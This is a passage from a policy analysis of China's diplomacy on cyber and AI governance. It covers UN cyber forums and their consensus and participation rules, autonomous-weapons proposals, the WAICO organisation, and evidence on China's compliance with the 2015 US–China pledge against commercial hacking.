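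Wang was criticizing a French proposal, backed by the EU, for a cyber programme of action that would focus on carrying out what states had already agreed. His comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty works as an argument about the forum's agenda, but it is weak as a legal argument because that treaty was binding from the start, while the cyber framework consists largely of voluntary norms. Wang did not say that the framework should become a treaty.

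China would find it hard to extend the comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty to AI, although Wang called the cyber process an "important model for global governance in other emerging areas". The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and requires its other members to do without. China is one of the five, but it stayed out of the treaty until 1992, almost three decades after its first nuclear test. A similar AI treaty would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it was signed. If that were the United States, Beijing would see the treaty as the kind of technological monopoly it already complains about.

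### Why Western governments refuse

The EU opposes new binding rules mainly because states have not yet carried out the rules they have. In July 2025 it called for more detail on what the 11 norms, international law and confidence-building measures require, and objected that the draft report gave too much weight to ideas without consensus. South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia took a similar view. Israel added that states must first agree on how existing law applies and do not currently need a new legal instrument.

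The United States also supported existing law and the existing framework. In the same session it dissociated itself from the report's references to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, because it considers them a form of "soft global governance" inconsistent with American sovereignty. China also invokes sovereignty against international rules it dislikes, but it objects to different rules.

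Western governments give serious reasons for their position, but they do not oppose binding law on principle. Governments on both sides prefer binding rules that they helped to write. Western governments wrote the Budapest Convention and spent years persuading others to join it. They voted against starting the UN cybercrime talks in 2019, but they shaped the text once the talks began, and most of them then signed it.

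The refusal also makes China's position hard to assess, because China has never had to vote on an article that would ban something its intelligence services already do.

### Autonomous weapons

China's position on autonomous weapons gives a better idea of what it might accept, because it has described what it would ban. In April 2018 it told a UN expert group in Geneva that it favoured a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban their development.

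China's definition was very narrow. In a paper that year and again in 2022, it listed five characteristics of such weapons: they carry a lethal payload, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings and can go beyond what people expected of them. The 2022 paper called these weapons unacceptable and contrasted them with acceptable ones, which states could keep if they complied with humanitarian law.

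If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, so it would barely restrict China's armed forces. For example, a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would be legal. The ban would still have some value because it would rule out machines that no one can recall, and losing control is what many people fear most from advanced AI.

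China has also been cautious about resolutions that other governments drafted. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The resolution was not binding and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but China abstained. China more readily supports a ban it has worded itself than a process whose outcome it can't control.

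### Where each side stands on AI

In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hold back AI innovation, while President Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented this as Washington rejecting global rules and Beijing calling for cooperation. Washington had already taken this position in September 2025, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

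China's position commits it to little, although it sounds like the opposite. Almost any government could endorse keeping AI under human control, and the principle would have to be defined before it could bind anyone. China's call for an international body to govern AI has so far led to WAICO, but not to any limit on what Chinese developers may build.

The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, under President Biden, signed it that day. China had no part in negotiating it and has not signed. China's reasons for staying out of the Budapest Convention would apply to this convention as well.

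### Which binding obligations are within reach

The binding obligation China is most likely to accept is a duty to criminalize particular misuses of AI. This would suit China's existing law, leave enforcement to Chinese police, and resemble what China has already signed. The cybercrime convention already partly does this, since it covers fraud and hacking whether or not the criminal used AI. It also requires states to outlaw making or selling a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if it is intended for that use, although states may opt out of this part. The clause would probably cover a model trained specifically to break into networks. It would not cover a general-purpose model that is also very good at hacking, so it barely affects frontier developers.

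The main obstacle to such an agreement would be the United States, which has not signed the cybercrime convention and doubts the need for a protocol. Western governments would also reject a Chinese proposal to criminalise spreading false information with AI. A treaty limited to fraud, child abuse material, hacking tools and perhaps help with building biological weapons would be more likely to succeed.

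A narrow ban on systems that nobody can shut down is also possible. China has already proposed something similar for weapons, and neither country would give up much by agreeing to the ban. Because the US government dislikes global rules, a joint statement is more likely than a treaty.

Binding limits on training frontier models are much further off. They would restrict the state and its leading companies and would need verification, and nothing China has signed or proposed on cyber issues resembles this. Outside cyber issues, though, China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepted international inspectors at its chemical plants, under a treaty that bound the United States on the same terms. It might accept binding limits and inspection for AI if Washington were willing to be bound too, but at the end of 2026 Washington is not.

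## Coalitions, choice of forum and rules of procedure

China's ability to get the rules it wants, or block those it doesn't, depends on which governments back it, who hosts the talks and how participants reach decisions. China has few steady partners on cyber issues and relies heavily on the consensus rule, but it has recently gained more supporters on AI.

### Partners at the UN

China's first cyber coalition was the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), which it founded in 2001 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The 2011 code of conduct grew out of the group's work on information security. The SCO has since admitted India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus, which probably makes it harder to unite behind a text on internet controls.

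SCO leaders have also adopted a statement on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, they agreed to coordinate governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" and to balance development and security in international regulation. Members can choose to help pay for one another's AI projects. These promises give China language to cite elsewhere, but they don't limit what any member may build.

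At the UN, China belongs to a looser group of governments that call themselves like-minded. A United Nations compendium lists the eleven that issued a joint statement on the OEWG's final report in July 2025: Belarus, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Nicaragua, Niger, Russia, Sudan, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The membership varies by statement. A year later, at the first plenary of the Global Mechanism, Nicaragua spoke for eight governments: Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Neither list includes any of the four Central Asian governments that sponsored the 2015 code.

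The group wants legally binding agreements and a government-run process with restricted access for outsiders, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). The group is small, whereas the EU's delegate at the same session spoke for 37 governments, about a fifth of the UN's members.

China finds more support on particular clauses. In July 2025 Pakistan and Indonesia joined China, Iran and Cuba in defending a line saying that states should use ICTs for "exclusively peaceful purposes", as Digital Watch reported. They feared that weaker wording would seem to legitimise force in cyberspace. The United States, Brazil and others replied that states already use ICTs in war, so the text should stress the law that restrains such use. The final report kept the reference to peaceful purposes but dropped "exclusively".

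### The split of 2018

After the fifth GGE failed in 2017, Russia proposed an OEWG that any UN member could join, while the United States proposed another GGE of limited size. The General Assembly approved both in December 2018. Russia's resolution passed by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American one by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. China voted for the Russian resolution and against the American one.

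The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 governments must have voted for both the forum open to everyone and the smaller one. Those governments wanted a seat in the talks but weren't taking Russia's side against Washington. China and Russia could win a majority for the open forum, but they could not persuade that majority to give up the smaller one.

China already had a seat in every GGE, but the open forum gave it a larger audience of developing countries. The two forums worked in parallel until 2021, when Russia and the United States co-sponsored a resolution that welcomed both groups' results and supported a single process.

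China's support for consensus has limits. It backed the resolutions that created the OEWG in 2018 and the cybercrime committee in 2019, although dozens of governments objected to each. It also took part in the cybercrime talks, which did not require consensus. But it insists on consensus in forums that discuss what governments themselves may do.

### Where China parts from Russia

Russia has drafted a binding cyber treaty, while China supports one only in general terms. The two countries also differ in how they treat the people who run the talks. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Russia opened the Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026 by disputing how UN officials had handled the nomination of its chair, Egriselda López. In July China's delegate told López that a country's size did not matter in the job and expressed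 "full confidence" in her and her team.

China often takes a middle position on substance. At the March session, about 20 governments stressed putting existing commitments into practice, while China alone argued that developing the framework further mattered just as much. Russia asks for more than China does, so China can vote with Russia on most questions and still look like the more reasonable of the two.

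### Bodies of states and bodies of everyone

China's preference for intergovernmental bodies comes from an older dispute over who runs the internet. ICANN, a nonprofit corporation in California, coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. Engineers, companies and users take part in its decisions, while governments mainly advise its board. Until 2016 it worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. In China's view, a private body subject to American law should not manage a resource that every state depends on.

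The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, suits China better because only governments vote there, each with one vote. At a 2012 ITU conference in Dubai, China, Russia and several Arab states proposed giving all governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but then withdrew the proposal. China and 88 other states signed the treaty the conference produced. The United States and most European governments refused, partly because they feared the treaty would bring the internet under ITU authority. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022.

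China has no great objection to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where anyone can speak and nobody makes decisions. Wang was content for companies and NGOs to discuss cyber issues where no government had to act on what they said. In July 2025 he named the IGF as one of many places where they could do so, and complained that governments had only the OEWG.

China has also held its own forum, the World Internet Conference, in the town of Wuzhen since 2014. On the last night of the first conference, the organisers pushed a draft declaration under delegates' hotel doors, asking them to respect internet sovereignty. They dropped it after some delegates objected. In 2022 China turned the conference into an international organisation based in Beijing, whose members include Alibaba and Tencent. China therefore does not object in principle to companies taking part, at least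 when it is the host.

China has had limited success in writing these preferences into UN texts on the internet. In 2024 governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on digital cooperation. *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024) describes a 76-page compilation of proposed amendments. China wanted governments to prevent the spread of information that endangers national security, treat economic development as the "primary and basic human right", and stop using sanctions that harm other countries' digital economies.

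China also asked, together with Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria, to delete a planned UN advisory service on digital human rights. Japan wanted it deleted too, for different reasons. Sweden and Zambia, which ran the negotiations, left many of China's amendments out of their next draft, and the Compact that leaders adopted that September still refers to an advisory service.

The General Assembly's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN summit that led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), made the IGF permanent. This did little harm to China's interests, since the IGF still cannot make rules.

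### The consensus rule and the agenda

Governments have agreed that the Global Mechanism takes decisions by consensus, but they disagree about what counts as a decision. The like-minded group applies the rule to procedure as well as substance, which would let one government block the choice of a discussion topic as easily as a new norm.

China's delegate gave the fullest argument for this reading in July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate said that the forum's conclusions matter as global rules only if every country can accept them, and that the chair would turn consensus into a kind of vote by picking the topics that seem to have the most support. China proposed that governments either agree on topics unanimously or let each country raise whatever it considers important.

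The legitimacy argument for consensus is persuasive for voluntary norms, because nobody enforces them and a government that lost a vote would ignore the result. Consensus also gives Kiribati the same veto as China. The argument is less persuasive for choosing topics, since a government can discuss ransomware without accepting any rule about it. Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) describes consensus as a de facto veto that some states fear losing, along with the influence it gives them.

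China's delegate also rejected appeals to "UN practice", arguing that some General Assembly committees vote and others work by consensus, so UN practice doesn't determine which method to use. The delegate wrongly cited the Third Committee as a body that never votes. It regularly votes on the human rights records of particular countries. But the broader point is fair, because UN bodies do follow different rules and governments have to choose among them.

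China has also used the agenda to protect the existing framework, whose five "pillars" are threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. Wang argued in July 2025 that governments would gradually abandon the framework if the new forum organised its work around practical problems such as resilience. He added that the session could succeed without creating any thematic groups, but governments compromised on two, one of which deals with specific security challenges across all five pillars.

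Many governments have suggested discussing ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure, while China prefers data security, supply chains and the evidence behind attribution. In 2025 China and Russia argued that ransomware belonged in cybercrime forums and that the OEWG should deal only with threats to international peace. Western governments replied that criminals often work in line with a state's interests or operate from its territory with impunity. If China's view prevails, a government can cooperate against criminals in a cybercrime forum without answering for hackers on its territory in the OEWG.

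Consensus can stall even modest proposals. In 2025, governments put off a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the 11 norms, although it had broad support. Digital Watch does not identify China as the government that stopped it. China called for a balance between norms and international law. It also wanted to delete a paragraph on commercial hacking tools, saying the paragraph ignored states, which it called the main source of the threat.

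China noted that the governments defending that paragraph were the same ones that opposed new norms. The same reasoning would apply to the checklist, since a forum that only implements existing norms has in effect decided that no more are needed. Brazil has since suggested the checklist as a topic for the first thematic group.

### Objections to outside organisations

Companies, universities and NGOs can attend the Global Mechanism's formal meetings only if no government objects. In 2026 the procedure worked as follows:

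1. Organisations applied to the UN secretariat between 7 and 30 April, and the secretariat sent all the names to governments.
2. Governments had until 20 May to object in writing. A single objection was enough to exclude an organisation from plenaries and review conferences. The objecting government could give the chair its reasons but did not have to.
3. The chair published the information she had received on 1 June. She then had up to three months to talk to the governments concerned.
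4. She reported to the July plenary, where other governments could comment but not overrule an objection.

Of the 92 organisations that applied, 50 were not admitted. Russia objected to 43 of them. Eight governments objected in all, and López persuaded none of them to change their minds. The United Nations transcript of the debate contains many complaints, mostly about Russia. Russia replied that the organisations it had rejected made unfounded political accusations about cyberattacks or spread propaganda. Poland answered that one of them, a research centre at the University of Łódź, had done neither.

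EU governments used the veto once, against Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions. Estonia told the plenary that the company's group holds a licence from the FSB, Russia's security service, and that the EU had published its reasons. The United States said it had not objected to anyone.

Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), whose own organisations were among the 50, argue in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that poorer countries lose the most, because rich governments can consult experts at home. Kiribati made a similar point in the debate when it asked governments to explain their objections, since a small state may otherwise lose a useful partner without learning why.

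No speaker in that debate named China as an objector, but China had helped to defend the rule that Russia used. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) reports that Russia and China led resistance to outside participation throughout the OEWG. In July 2025 Wang said that China welcomed outsiders in principle, but as a supplement. He pointed out that the GGEs had produced the 11 norms without outsiders, and he accused some organisations of taking money from foreign governments and spreading disinformation on their behalf.

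Wang's main demand was that a government should have no duty to enter consultations after it objects, and he got most of what he wanted. The chair now holds consultations, but a government can end the matter by repeating its objection.

Wang's concern about foreign funding has some basis, and the EU's case against Positive Technologies reflects a similar worry about state ties. The difference is in how governments use the veto. If a government objects to one company and publishes its reasons, the company can reply. His historical argument is weaker. Governments wrote the 11 norms by themselves, but private companies own much of the infrastructure the norms protect and usually see the attacks first.

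The argument now concerns the thematic groups. China's delegate told the July plenary that the rules for plenaries should also apply to these groups. Otherwise, the delegate said, governments would trust the groups' conclusions less, and the groups would become mere workshops or side events. The delegate suggested that governments wanting to hear from other organisations could invite them to a separate room. China also wanted governments to choose the topics before finding suitable experts, so that experts would not set the agenda.

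Russia is stricter. It would admit only briefers to the groups, and every government would have to approve each briefing. Canada, the United Kingdom and many others say the groups are informal and therefore open, as the OEWG's informal meetings were in May 2024. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) cites the 2025 agreement, which provides for the groups to meet with technical experts "and other stakeholders".

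China's fear for the groups' authority seems exaggerated. Outsiders cannot vote, and any recommendation still needs consensus, so a government that listens to Microsoft or a university keeps its full power to refuse. It does have to hear criticism it might prefer to avoid. Restrictions also affect some outsiders more than others. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) calls López's support for NGOs debatable, although NAIIS, itself an NGO, had just taken part in one of her informal meetings.

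### The quarrel over facilitators

In March 2026 López proposed to appoint two co-facilitators for each thematic group, one from a developed and one from a developing country, after consulting governments. The EU, Japan, Egypt, Nigeria, Senegal and Malaysia were among those that supported this. Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba said that governments had to approve the appointments by consensus.

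The facilitators will guide discussions, influence agendas and carry recommendations to the plenary, so the posts matter. China argued that in almost three decades of UN cyber talks nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus. Russia objected to the even split, because developed countries make up less than a fifth of the UN's members. Iran had the best legal argument, because an early draft of the 2025 agreement would have let the chair appoint facilitators, and governments removed that clause when they could not agree on it.

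López's supporters replied that chairs of General Assembly bodies normally make such appointments. South Korea added that no agreement can foresee every procedural question, and that it would support a chair who had consulted widely. On 29 June López appointed facilitators from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands.

At the July plenary, the eight like-minded governments dissociated themselves from the procedure and said they would not treat it as a precedent. Russia said it did not recognise the decision. The facilitators kept their posts. The consensus rule did not help the objectors, because reversing an appointment would also have required everyone's agreement.

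The group did not try to stop the forum from working. Iran and Russia held up the agenda in March over wording on gaps in international law and possible new obligations, but in July governments adopted an agenda for both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection. China has its own reasons to keep the forum going. Wang called its creation one of the two great achievements of 27 years of talks, and it gives China a permanent place to raise AI. But Washington could use the strict reading of consensus against China by keeping AI off the agenda.

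### The UN's AI bodies

China took its first major AI text to the General Assembly in 2024. Lynch reports that the May draft applied sovereign equality and non-interference to AI, criticised unilateral sanctions and did not mention human rights. European and American diplomats called it unbalanced, and the United States said it would oppose any challenge to its right to impose sanctions. The Assembly nevertheless adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity by consensus that summer. China had kept the subject that mattered most to those countries, in a text the United States could accept.

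China and Zambia chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which holds seminars and other events. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, counts 80 countries and UN entities in the group. It is many times larger than the like-minded group in the cyber talks, but its members have less to agree on.

The UN has also created two AI bodies, which grew out of the Global Digital Compact. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and assess research without prescribing policy. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them, so no single government can block a candidate as Russia blocked 43 organisations. China accepted this arrangement, so its record on outside experts is better in AI than in cyber, although the panel's mandate excludes military AI and its findings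 are not binding.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. López co-chairs both it and the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct sees a chance to connect the two subjects but warns that they may be discussed separately. At the Geneva meeting, the United States argued that heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

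### WAICO

Ten days later, on 16 July, China's foreign minister signed the agreement that established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its 29 founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and ten African countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

At the end of July, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). That brought the total to at least 37 governments, about as many as the EU's delegate speaks for in the cyber talks.

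The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, is not a founding member of WAICO, and neither is Canada, the United Kingdom or any EU country. China is therefore the only WAICO member among the countries that make the most advanced models.

Any burdens that WAICO's members have taken on are hard to identify. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. It names Shanghai as the headquarters and says that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry mentions no limits on models, no inspections and no duty to report accidents.

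Basu expects China to build agreement within WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. China and its SCO partners did much the same with information security between 2009 and 2011. WAICO starts with a broader membership, and China can offer its members models, training and data centres, which the sponsors of the code of conduct could not offer.

### What developing countries have agreed to

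Basu finds that developing countries have not fully aligned with China on AI. They buy Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars, but they also want help from the United States and the EU, and many see value in human rights safeguards. They had not yet backed WAICO when Basu wrote in May 2026. That changed with the signatures in July, but the broader finding still fits the evidence.

Brazil, for example, is a founding member of WAICO, but in the same month it welcomed the facilitators whom China opposed, asked the thematic groups to draw on a wide range of outside expertise, and joined the Swiss-led statement on humanitarian law in cyberspace. Egypt, which supplied one of the facilitators, shares China's openness to a binding cyber treaty but regretted that the 2025 report had so little on international law.

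Even Sudan, which signed the like-minded group's statement in 2025, told the Global Mechanism in March 2026 that outside organisations could improve its discussions. Sudan did not join the group's statement that July, but it signed the WAICO agreement two weeks later. Governments like these choose sides issue by issue. Joining WAICO shows that they want help with AI and do not mind getting it from China, but it is weak evidence that they would vote with China on who may test a frontier model or whether an AI company may speak at the UN.

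American policy may make China's task easier. Basu notes that the Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and withdrawn from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes online rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries with cybersecurity. Governments that want training for their officials now have fewer American offers to compare with China's.

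### The forum China would choose for AI

China would most likely want the UN to host any general agreement on AI, and would use WAICO to prepare positions and distribute help. But WAICO cannot produce a useful limit on frontier models while the United States stays out, because the limit would restrain only one of the two leading countries. China would have to negotiate that limit with the United States, either bilaterally or in a small group.

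China's complaints about "small circles" would probably not prevent small-group talks on AI safety. It took part in every GGE, none of which had more than 25 members, and it objects mainly to circles that leave it out. An agreement could plausibly follow the same route as the 2015 norms, with a few capable states settling the text and the General Assembly then endorsing it. China would want that endorsement more than the United States would.

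China would also ask for consensus on everything, including the agenda and the choice of officials. This would hardly matter in an agreement between two governments, since either can refuse anyway. In a larger agreement it could make verification unworkable, because a government under suspicion could block the appointment of inspectors or the adoption of their findings. China has accepted a different rule by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. So it might accept majority decisions in a technical body, but nothing in its cyber diplomacy suggests that it would propose them.

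AI companies would probably have a smaller role than Western governments want. China would let governments bring their own companies as advisers and invite others to give briefings, but it would resist giving foreign developers or NGOs their own seats. This would be a loss in negotiations over frontier AI, since a few American and Chinese firms have much of the knowledge about how to monitor a training run. Negotiators could still draw on most of that knowledge if each government brought its own firms.

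China is more likely to accept outside scientists, provided that governments approve the list and the scientists only assess evidence. The most likely exceptions are researchers who publish accusations against Chinese laboratories or take money from Western governments, because Wang objected to outsiders in the cyber talks on those grounds.

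## The 2015 US–China commitment on commercial espionage

In September 2015 China promised the United States that it would not hack foreign companies to help its own. The United States could punish China for breaking the promise, and a private security company had already been counting Chinese intrusions for more than two years. Few if any of China's other cyber commitments have such a record of conduct before and after. Several other things changed in China during the same years, which makes this a poor experiment, but no other case in the cyber record is a better test of whether China complies with a limit it has accepted.

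### The promise and what it left out

At the end of President Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business data, to give companies or industries a competitive edge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the commitment as item 48 of its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The same item set up a hotline and a regular dialogue between law-enforcement officials.

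The promise was narrow, since a government broke it only if it carried out or knowingly supported theft for a commercial purpose. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of 1.3 billion people, which Obama said he understood (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

Spying for the state remained acceptable under the 2015 promise. China could steal the plans of a fighter jet for its air force but not a solar company's prices for a Chinese exporter. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, apparently Chinese, had taken data on 22 million people from its personnel office. Segal recalls in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that American officials treated this as ordinary espionage.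 The director of national intelligence even said he "kind of" saluted the hackers.

The United States had drawn the line between commercial espionage and other spying, and few other countries would recognise it, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). The distinction suited Washington, which spied on a very large scale but, Obama said, never for commercial gain, so the United States gave up nothing that it admitted doing. China accepted much less than its own principle of cyber sovereignty demands, since that principle would rule out both kinds of spying. In return it got a promise that was reciprocal on paper and did not require it to admit past theft.

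### The threat of sanctions

Washington had been building pressure on China for two years. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of people responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets.

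In the weeks before Xi's visit, officials leaked that the White House was considering sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets. Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset". Segal thought the threat had worked, but asked whether China was only trying to protect a summit that mattered to Xi at home.

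Obama kept the threat of sanctions after Xi made the commitment. He said at the press conference that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking. A reporter asked Xi whether China would prosecute people who had hacked American businesses and whether it would respond to sanctions with its own. Xi answered neither question directly, saying that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets and would take seriously any information the United States provided.

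China made a similar promise to the United Kingdom a month later, and the G20 countries accepted the same norm in November 2015. *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) lists Germany, Russia and Canada among the countries that had agreed to mutual limits on cyber activity with China by June 2017. Most of these governments had far less leverage over China than Washington did. China would have given up little by making these extra promises if it had already decided to cut back on commercial hacking.

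### What FireEye counted

Mandiant's parent company, FireEye, published the main evidence on compliance nine months after the summit. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. FireEye found 262 network compromises, in which a group had broken into a victim's network from outside, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries or territories.

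FireEye published the monthly numbers only as a graph, so later writers have read different values from it. A 2017 Cipher Brief article written from inside the company gives one set of figures. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimates the monthly values from the graph, and MIT Technology Review gives a figure for the 2013 peak.

| | 2013 | Around the start of 2015 | At the agreement | Afterwards | Share of the fall before the agreement |
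|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | over 60 | just over 30 | about 24 | a handful | about 65% |
| MIT Technology Review (2013) and Chua (later years) | just over 70 | 35 | 10 | 3 | about 90% |

In both sets of figures, most of the decline came before the agreement. The last column is a simple calculation. If a "handful" means five, the Cipher Brief figures fell by 55, with 36 of that before the agreement. The figures in the second row fell by 67, with 60 of that before the agreement.

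The graph must show how many break-ins were in progress each month, though its numbers are often described as attacks per month. At 60 new break-ins a month, FireEye would have passed its total of 262 within five months. An intrusion that lasted a year appears 12 times, so the number falls some time after hackers decide to stop. It also falls when victims get better at removing them.

Bargaining over the agreement could have caused some of the decline that came before it, so that earlier decline does not show that the agreement did nothing. By Chua's reading, the count fell from 35 in December 2014 to 10 in September 2015, more than a third of the whole decline. During those months Obama signed the sanctions order and the two governments negotiated. FireEye suspected that Chinese officials might have arranged the last drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

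Chua argues that the agreement also sped up the decline, because the count fell by 57 percent in the eight months before it (from 35 to 15) and by 70 percent in the eight months after (from 10 to 3). But the later figures are too small to support this comparison. If he misread the last bar by two and the count was 5, the later fall would be 50 percent and the conclusion would reverse. He also found that the count varied much less from month to month after September 2015, but a count already close to zero has little room to vary.

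### How far to trust the numbers

FireEye could see only what happened to its customers and to the victims who hired it. Porter, then the company's chief intelligence strategist, replied that these included more than half of the Fortune 500. He conceded that Chinese groups might have become stealthier, or might be stealing from firms without outside security or from American firms' foreign subsidiaries and partners. But he thought some security company or victim would almost certainly have noticed if theft had continued on the earlier scale.

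The graph is least reliable in its final months. Victims often discover a break-in long after it starts, and FireEye published its study only weeks after the data ended. Some intrusions from early 2016 were probably still undetected, which would exaggerate the fall after the agreement. Porter's account a year later put the theft of American intellectual property at "near-zero levels", which makes this less of a worry.

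A more basic problem is that FireEye counted all intrusions, while the promise covered only commercial ones. Between the summit and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One began gathering files on navigation software from an American technology firm, and three others got into four semiconductor and chemical firms, though FireEye did not see them take anything. Navigation software is useful to both air forces and car makers. FireEye admitted that it could not tell whether such a case was commercial spying without knowing who eventually used the data.

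The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) also testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported new Chinese intrusions within weeks of the summit, but a year later its chief technology officer called the change "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years". Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

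FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent a decline, since it sold protection against Chinese hackers. In August 2016 it announced layoffs of about a tenth of its staff, which its executives blamed on the fall in Chinese activity. The drop in detected hacking was almost certainly real, but its cause is much less clear.

### Why hacking fell

If American pressure caused the decline, the decline should follow American actions and be strongest for American victims, and hacking should return once the pressure stops working. The timing fits fairly well. The count began to fall in mid-2014, about when the Justice Department charged the five officers, and according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the most dramatic drop came in the summer of 2015, when sanctions looked likely. In the same story, FireEye's chief executive also credited the embarrassment Mandiant caused by exposing the hacking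 in 2013. But the count peaked in September 2013, seven months after that exposure, so publicity alone does not seem to have deterred anyone.

One group that FireEye followed stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but went on to compromise others in Taiwan, India and Japan, sometimes using American servers. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Both findings are consistent with hackers avoiding Americans in particular, but also with China turning to military and political targets closer to home.

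Another explanation is that Xi wanted to reduce corruption in the army. Some army hackers had been stealing for companies on the side. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned enterprise "hired" Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence, and the Cipher Brief article reports that some of the groups that hacked American companies also hacked Chinese ones. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had 16 senior officers under investigation by January 2015. Lewis, the consultant to the UN's 2015 expert group, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. The Cipher Brief article concludes that China agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted.

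If Xi's anti-corruption campaign and military reorganization caused the decline, army units should account for most of it, and hacking should have fallen in every targeted country. Nobody outside FireEye can check this, because the company did not publish its counts by agency or by country over time. The dates do not fit especially well. Xi was already promising to fight corruption in January 2013, months before hacking peaked, and the army did not move its hackers into the new Strategic Support Force until December 31, 2015, when nearly all of the decline was over. Preparations for the move may have reduced hacking earlier. FireEye also found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, which counts against any theory that relies on a single order from the top.

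A third possibility is that the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Unnamed American officials told the Washington Post in 2015 that the charges against army officers had shifted much of the activity there. If so, army groups should go quiet while the ministry's hackers and contractors carry on, and some of the hacking should resurface later. The later American charges fit this well, since nearly all of them concern people linked to the ministry. But several of those operations began years before 2014, so the ministry was continuing its own work, not just taking over the army's.

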